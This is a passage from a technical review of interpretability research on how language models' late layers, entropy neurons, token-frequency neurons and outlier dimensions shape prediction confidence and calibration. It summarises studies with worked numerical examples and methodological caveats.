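In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 32 layers, accuracy stays near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22, then rises and levels off around layer 26. The expected calibration error (ECE) keeps rising until about layer 28 and then falls up to the last layer, while accuracy barely changes. Joshi and colleagues call this fall a "confidence correction phase". They found similar patterns in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In tasks that require more reasoning, accuracy rises more gradually, so it is harder to distinguish a correction in confidence from an improvement in the answers.

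Unlike the experiments with capitals, this study includes wrong answers and measures calibration directly. It suggests that the last few layers reduce overconfidence on this kind of question. However, the earlier overconfidence is a property of the logit-lens reading, which training never used as a prediction. The fall in overconfidence also happens over several layers, so it may have a different cause from the drop in the final layer of GPT-2 small.

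*Calibration Across Layers* scores each layer on its own top answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which uses intermediate layers to improve calibration across languages, instead scores confidence against the model's final answer, since that is the only answer a user sees. The two methods can give different results, because a layer might be badly calibrated about its own answer but still indicate well whether the final answer is right.

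Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in Phi-2's residual stream that improves calibration. They scaled the changes made by each of the last three layers to the same length and averaged them. Adding a small amount of this direction to the stream lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But it didn't carry over to Mistral or Llama-2.

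This effect may not be specific to the calibration direction. Adding any vector that is unrelated to the answers makes the stream longer, and normalisation then shrinks the logits. For example, a vector half as long as the stream and at right angles to it would shrink the existing logits by about 11%. This makes every prediction less confident, which improves the ECE of any overconfident model. Ruling this out would require comparing the calibration direction with random directions of the same length.

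### Whether the correction responds to mistakes

A late layer could improve calibration in two ways. It could lower confidence by a fixed amount, which training has set to suit typical text, or it could lower confidence more when the model is likely to be wrong. The ECE can't distinguish them. In the example with 95% confidence and 70% accuracy, lowering every answer to 70% reduces the ECE to zero but gives no hint as to which answers are wrong. The vector $b$ would make a fixed correction, because it is the same for every prompt. (Its effect on a probability would still depend on how high that probability was beforehand.)

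*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on whether news articles were real or fake, using three collections of articles. All nine combinations of model and collection showed late overconfidence followed by a correction. The correction was almost complete for Llama on the LUN collection, where accuracy was 87% and the final ECE was 0.016. On GossipCop, a harder collection, the three models ended with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.29.

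The researchers then used versions of the articles that another language model had rewritten in the style of well-known publications, so that fake articles read like CNN or the *New York Times* and real ones like a tabloid. Llama's accuracy on LUN fell to an average of about 49%, and its ECE rose to about 0.34. If Llama was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 82%, only slightly below its confidence on the original articles. The most damaging set of rewrites lowered accuracy to significantly below 50% in all nine combinations.

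The correction that worked on ordinary articles did little when the model was wrong much more often. A roughly fixed adjustment would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove that the adjustment is fixed, because the rewriting may have removed the clues that normally indicate an error. Singh and colleagues also point out that unusual text might make the models worse at any task, and that they still need a control task on the same articles.

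*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) compared right and wrong answers in five models on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability of the model's final choice rose sharply at about the same layer whether or not the choice was correct. After that, wrong choices had a consistently lower probability than correct ones, but both probabilities kept changing in parallel across layers. The models also tended to settle on wrong answers in slightly later layers, though the correlation was usually below 0.3.

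This is evidence against the idea that a late layer picks out doubtful answers and lowers their probability. However, Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear map for each layer to approximate the final prediction. If a layer is consistently overconfident, the map can correct for it, so the method may hide the overshoot that Joshi and colleagues found with the logit lens. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) nevertheless reports a similar pattern for short factual questions in four models. The answer appears at a single layer, at least halfway through the network, and wrong answers appear in the same way as right ones.

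The late layers may still have access to information about likely mistakes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of a 36-layer forecasting model to predict whether its forecasts would be correct. The classifiers worked best on layers 19 to 24. Even before the model began reasoning, a classifier ranked a correct forecast above an incorrect one about 76% of the time. As with the "-ing" probes, though, this doesn't show that the last layers use the information.

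Training can apparently teach a model to make better use of its internal signal of uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence as a digit, and the model then gave low confidence for most of its mistakes. The paper suggests that the signal already existed and that training mainly changed how late layers turn it into a digit. This doesn't explain why the probability of the correct answer drops after "the capital of France is", because stated confidence isn't the same as the probability of the answer token.

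### Factual accuracy from reading or changing late layers

If late layers change how likely correct answers are, comparing layers might help a model choose better answers. The best-known attempt is DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2024. It scores each plausible token by

$$\log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(w)}{q_{\text{early}}(w)}$$

where $q$ is the logit-lens probability after the final layer or a chosen earlier one. This rewards tokens that gained probability between the two layers, on the assumption that later layers add factual knowledge.

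When the last layer lowers the probability of the correct answer, it matters which earlier layer it is compared with. Suppose "Paris" falls from 50% to 20% in the last layer while "not" rises from 5% to 10%. Comparing the last layer only with the one before it would favour "not", because its probability doubled while that of "Paris" fell by more than half. DoLa is designed to avoid such comparisons by choosing the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.

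*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models and found that most didn't benefit. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on TruthfulQA, where the model must pick the one true answer, and on FACTOR, where it must pick the correct continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA, standard | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, standard | FACTOR, DoLa |
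|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

The gains for Llama 1 are real, although part of the improvement originally reported came from treating the scores as log-probabilities without normalising them. On TruthfulQA, correct and incorrect answers both have low probabilities until they rise at the same layer, so an early layer gives little information about which is right. Da Silva and colleagues offer this as a reason for the failures elsewhere, and it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found using a different lens.

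Some newer methods are more selective. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) tracks how the probability of each candidate token changes over the higher layers of Llama-2-7B, instead of comparing whole predictions. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) changes the output of selected attention heads, which improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy and calibration on SciQ, a set of science questions. An older method of steering attention heads made both worse in Mistral-7B. These results show that changes inside a model can improve factual answers, but the heads they target aren't the final-layer components that lower the probability of capitals.

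Lv and colleagues' intervention raised the probability of correct capitals, but they don't report how many more questions the model answered correctly. If subtracting $b$ mostly takes probability away from words such as "not", the model will name a capital more often without becoming better at choosing the right one.

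## Neurons that change confidence without favouring any token

The final layer can lower the probability of a correct answer by favouring other tokens, but it can also do so while hardly favouring any. Gurnee and colleagues found such a case while examining the neurons with the largest weights in one of their retrained GPT-2 medium models. Weight decay penalises large weights, so they expected these neurons to be important. Most of them activated only at the start of a text.

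The neuron with the 15th largest weights, L23.945, was more puzzling. It is in the last of the model's 24 layers, and its vocabulary reading has the lowest variance of any neuron in the model. It therefore raises or lowers all logits by nearly the same amount, and a uniform shift does not change the softmax output. But a neuron in the last layer can affect only the logits, so it was unclear why training had kept its weights so large.

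The neuron works through the final normalisation. It adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

### Shrinking every logit or lowering one

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The table compares halving all three logits with subtracting 2 from the first.

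| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at the start | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| All logits halved | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Token A lowered by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |

Both changes make the model less confident in token A. Halving the logits keeps the tokens in the same order, whereas lowering only A's logit creates a tie with B. Halving the logits has the same effect as doubling the temperature, a number users can divide the logits by when generating text.

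A neuron needs a lot of weight to do this. If the stream has length $r$ and the neuron adds a vector of length $a$ at right angles to it, the logits shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+a^2}}$$

Halving them requires an $a$ of about 1.7 times $r$. (The order of the tokens is certain to survive only if normalisation adds no constant of its own. GPT-2's does add a learned constant after dividing, and this part doesn't shrink.)

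To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the normalisation scale and the entropy, but mostly left the rank of the correct next token unchanged. They called it an entropy neuron. A neuron in the layer before, L22.2882, has nearly opposite output weights (a cosine of −0.886) and had the opposite effect.

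In some cases, however, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. This could happen if the stream already has a negative component along the neuron's direction. Suppose that component is −3 and the stream has a length of 4 in all the other directions, for a total length of 5. Adding 2 changes the component to −1 and shortens the stream to about 4.1, so the logits grow. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that setting an activation to a fixed value doesn't show how the model uses the neuron on ordinary text.

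### Directions that the unembedding ignores

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the directions that make this possible. They used singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream and the factor by which the unembedding stretches each one. In GPT-2 small, these factors drop sharply to almost zero near the 755th of the 768 directions. Along the remaining dozen or so directions, even a long vector barely changes the differences between logits.

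To see how much of a neuron's output goes there, they calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{out}\rVert}{\lVert w_{out}\rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the 12 most weakly stretched directions. A random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125. The six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small write almost entirely in these directions.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the normalisation scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. An analysis that assumes a fixed scale, such as the vocabulary reading, would therefore miss much of these neurons' effect.

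The researchers found entropy neurons in all seven models they examined, but how much the neurons depended on normalisation varied. Holding the normalisation scale fixed removed about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. In the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, it removed only 30% to 40%, so most of the effect there came directly from changes to the logits.

Training with dropout may explain some of the variation. In a comparison of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia-160M, the unembedding of the one trained with dropout stretched its weakest directions less. This would let entropy neurons write along those directions with less direct effect on the logits, but the comparison measured only the unembedding.

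### Repeated text

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small is number 2378 in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average and compared the loss on each token. With the cap, the loss was slightly lower where the model was right and much higher where it was confidently wrong. In one example, the model predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss from this error. The researchers describe this pattern as hedging, and found it in the strongest entropy neuron in Llama-2-7B too.

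But anything that shrinks the logits has this effect. Halving the logits in the example above raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if A is the correct token, and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if C is correct. The pattern would appear even if the neuron's activation were unrelated to the risk of a mistake.

Repeated text gives better evidence that the activation depends on context. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. Its loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When they capped neuron 2378's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. In natural text with a repeated phrase of six tokens, the reduction was up to 20%.

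The signal comes partly from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Forcing the most important induction head to attend only to the first token cut neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to 4. Replacing the head's output with its average during repetition left the activation at about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general sign that text is repeating, not to the particular words. Adding the same average output during the first copy had little effect, so the sign isn't sufficient by itself.

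Another neuron, 2870, activates strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is riskiest. For example, if a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has another "Mr.", the next word could easily be a different name.

Both neurons reduce the model's confidence in continuing to copy. They shrink the top token's lead, whatever that token is, rather than suppressing a particular token as OPT's token detectors do.

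### Newer tests of entropy neurons

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying from the prompt when it contradicts what the model has learned. A typical prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy and then begins the same sentence again. The researchers replaced the activation of each of 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 with that neuron's average and recorded whether the model switched to the false answer.

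Ablating entropy neurons rarely made the model switch to the false answer in the prompt. Among prompts where the model had originally given its learned answer, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. Among prompts where it had given some other answer, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The largest such shift that Tighidet and colleagues highlight is 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B. They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but the effect is small in absolute terms.

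It may also have a different cause. The model always chose its top token, and Llama-3-8B's normalisation adds no constant, so a change of scale alone can't change the answer. The switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. The neurons selected in Llama-3-8B also have relatively short output weights. Like L23.945, they have almost no vocabulary effect, but their weights may be too short to change the scale much.

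*INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages consistently lowered the entropy of answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer changed almost nothing. The entropy neurons therefore normally make the model less confident, which agrees with the earlier results.

Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ in confidence from base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't account for the difference. But post-training could still change how strongly the neurons activate by altering earlier layers. Ruling this out would require comparing the neurons' activations in both models on the same text.

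### Models without normalisation

If entropy neurons work by changing the normalisation scale, they should stop working when the scale is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this in GPT-2. They replaced the changing scale with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and kept training the model so it could adjust. The final models predicted text only slightly worse than the originals.

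The researchers then replaced the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. This raised the loss for each neuron in the original model but didn't change it in the model without normalisation. The difference is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism.

The result in the original model also helps address the doubt about hedging. Replacing an activation with its average keeps a fixed reduction in confidence and removes only the variation between contexts. Since the loss rose, that variation must have improved the predictions. This doesn't show that the neurons detect mistakes, because responding to repeated text could produce the same improvement.

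Without normalisation, GPT-2 medium also became more overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives the first calibration error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the loss of entropy neurons is only part of the reason, because the other layers also receive inputs that vary more in size. Further training may have contributed too, because it weakened the entropy neurons even in a control model that kept its normalisation.

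### Moving towards word frequencies

Shrinking the logits moves a prediction towards giving every token the same probability. When the context gives little information about the next token, it is better to predict each token with its overall frequency in text, because some tokens, such as "the", are far more common than most. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's predictions are closer to these frequencies when the predictions have higher entropy.

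They went on to look for neurons that control this. If $f_w$ is the frequency of token $w$ in the training text, the relevant direction in the logits is

$$v_w = \log f_w - \frac{1}{V}\sum_u \log f_u$$

Adding $c$ times this direction multiplies the probability of each token $w$ by $f_w^{\,c}$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If $c$ is 0.1 and one token is a thousand times as common as another, the ratio of the common token's probability to the rarer one's doubles.

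The researchers replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average, then restored the logits' component along $v$. For some neurons, restoring this component undid much of the replacement's effect on the loss. They called these token-frequency neurons and found them in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small. For the clearest examples in Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small, restoring the component removed about 60% of the effect.

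A token-frequency neuron can lower common tokens rather than raise them. When neuron 417 in Pythia-410M's last layer is more active, the prediction moves closer to the token frequencies and becomes less confident, even though the neuron's output weights lower common tokens and raise rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so lowering those tokens brings the prediction closer to the frequencies.

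The same neuron can make the model more confident in other contexts, so it does not always lower confidence. On repeated text, entropy rose when the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its average, so activation above the average had been making the model more confident.

These neurons resemble the average-token vector that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2's final MLP layer, but that vector is constant, while a neuron's contribution changes with its activation and can point in either direction. Adding the vector also doesn't necessarily change each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. To check how closely the vector and the neurons are related, one could multiply the vector by the unembedding and compare the result with $v$.

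### Outlier dimensions

Larger models also have a built-in bias towards common tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an entry in the final vector, from which the model calculates its logits, an outlier dimension if its value was extreme on at least half of 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand.

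In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting the same number of randomly chosen dimensions to zero changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model. When the researchers kept only the outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens and chose "the" for almost a third of the passages.

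The push hardly depends on context. When Pythia-12B predicted "States", correctly or incorrectly, the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the". The model predicted "States" because the other dimensions favoured it even more strongly. This consistency makes outlier dimensions more like the average-token vector than like token-frequency neurons, whose activations vary. The last MLP layer's output weights and the constants in the final normalisation both contribute to the extreme values in Pythia-12B. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether outlier dimensions and token-frequency neurons are part of the same mechanism.

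Five of the eight models clearly use outlier dimensions to favour common tokens: Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-14B. Removing the dimensions barely affected accuracy in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Removing them from Stable-12B lowered accuracy a great deal, but that model's outlier dimensions didn't favour common tokens.

After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B already overpredicted common words such as "the" and "of", although it had only one outlier dimension. Outlier dimensions became numerous at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and removing them started to matter only then. Macocco and colleagues suggest that these dimensions took over predicting common words from the rest of the model, which could then specialise in using context.

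### Confidence that a model states in words

So far, confidence has meant the probability of the next token. A model can also state its confidence in writing, for example by answering a question and adding that it is 90% confident. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, investigated what makes these stated numbers too high in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

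The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To measure whether a model's logits favoured a high or low rating before it wrote the number, the researchers averaged the first-token logits of six high numbers, such as 85 and 90, and subtracted the average for six low ones, such as 10 and 20. They then replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct ones and selected the cases where this sharply lowered the stated confidence. Comparing the two versions of each case let them trace which components had produced the inflated number.

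The main components were MLP layers and attention heads in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across question sets. When Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections, the gap between high and low numbers shrank by 74% to 79%.

An entropy neuron couldn't do the same job. Suppose "9" has a logit of 4 and "2" has a logit of 2 when the model is about to write its confidence. Halving both logits makes the model less sure which digit to write, but "9" is still more likely than "2". To state a lower confidence, the model has to favour "2", and it could then be very sure of writing "2". Zhao and colleagues therefore measured a preference between tokens, which entropy neurons mostly leave unchanged.

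The structure of a transformer also separates the model's confidence in its next token from the confidence it states in words. A neuron in the last layer affects only the prediction at its own position, because attention at later positions reads from earlier layers. If an entropy neuron in the last layer makes the model less certain of "Paris", it can influence the stated confidence only by changing which answer the model writes. The model may still use the same earlier information for both kinds of confidence, but a finding about last-layer neurons doesn't establish that.

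Results don't carry over in the other direction either. Zhao and colleagues reduced Llama's calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.018 by replacing the outputs of ten components with averages. They note that their measure tracks the model's stated confidence, not its underlying uncertainty. The averages came from cases chosen because the stated confidence had dropped, so the intervention pushes all answers towards low confidence.

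It is also unclear whether the model became better at recognising its mistakes. The calibration error can't show this, and the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and correctness) is inconclusive. The intervention lowered the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161, but a model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would score 0.16.
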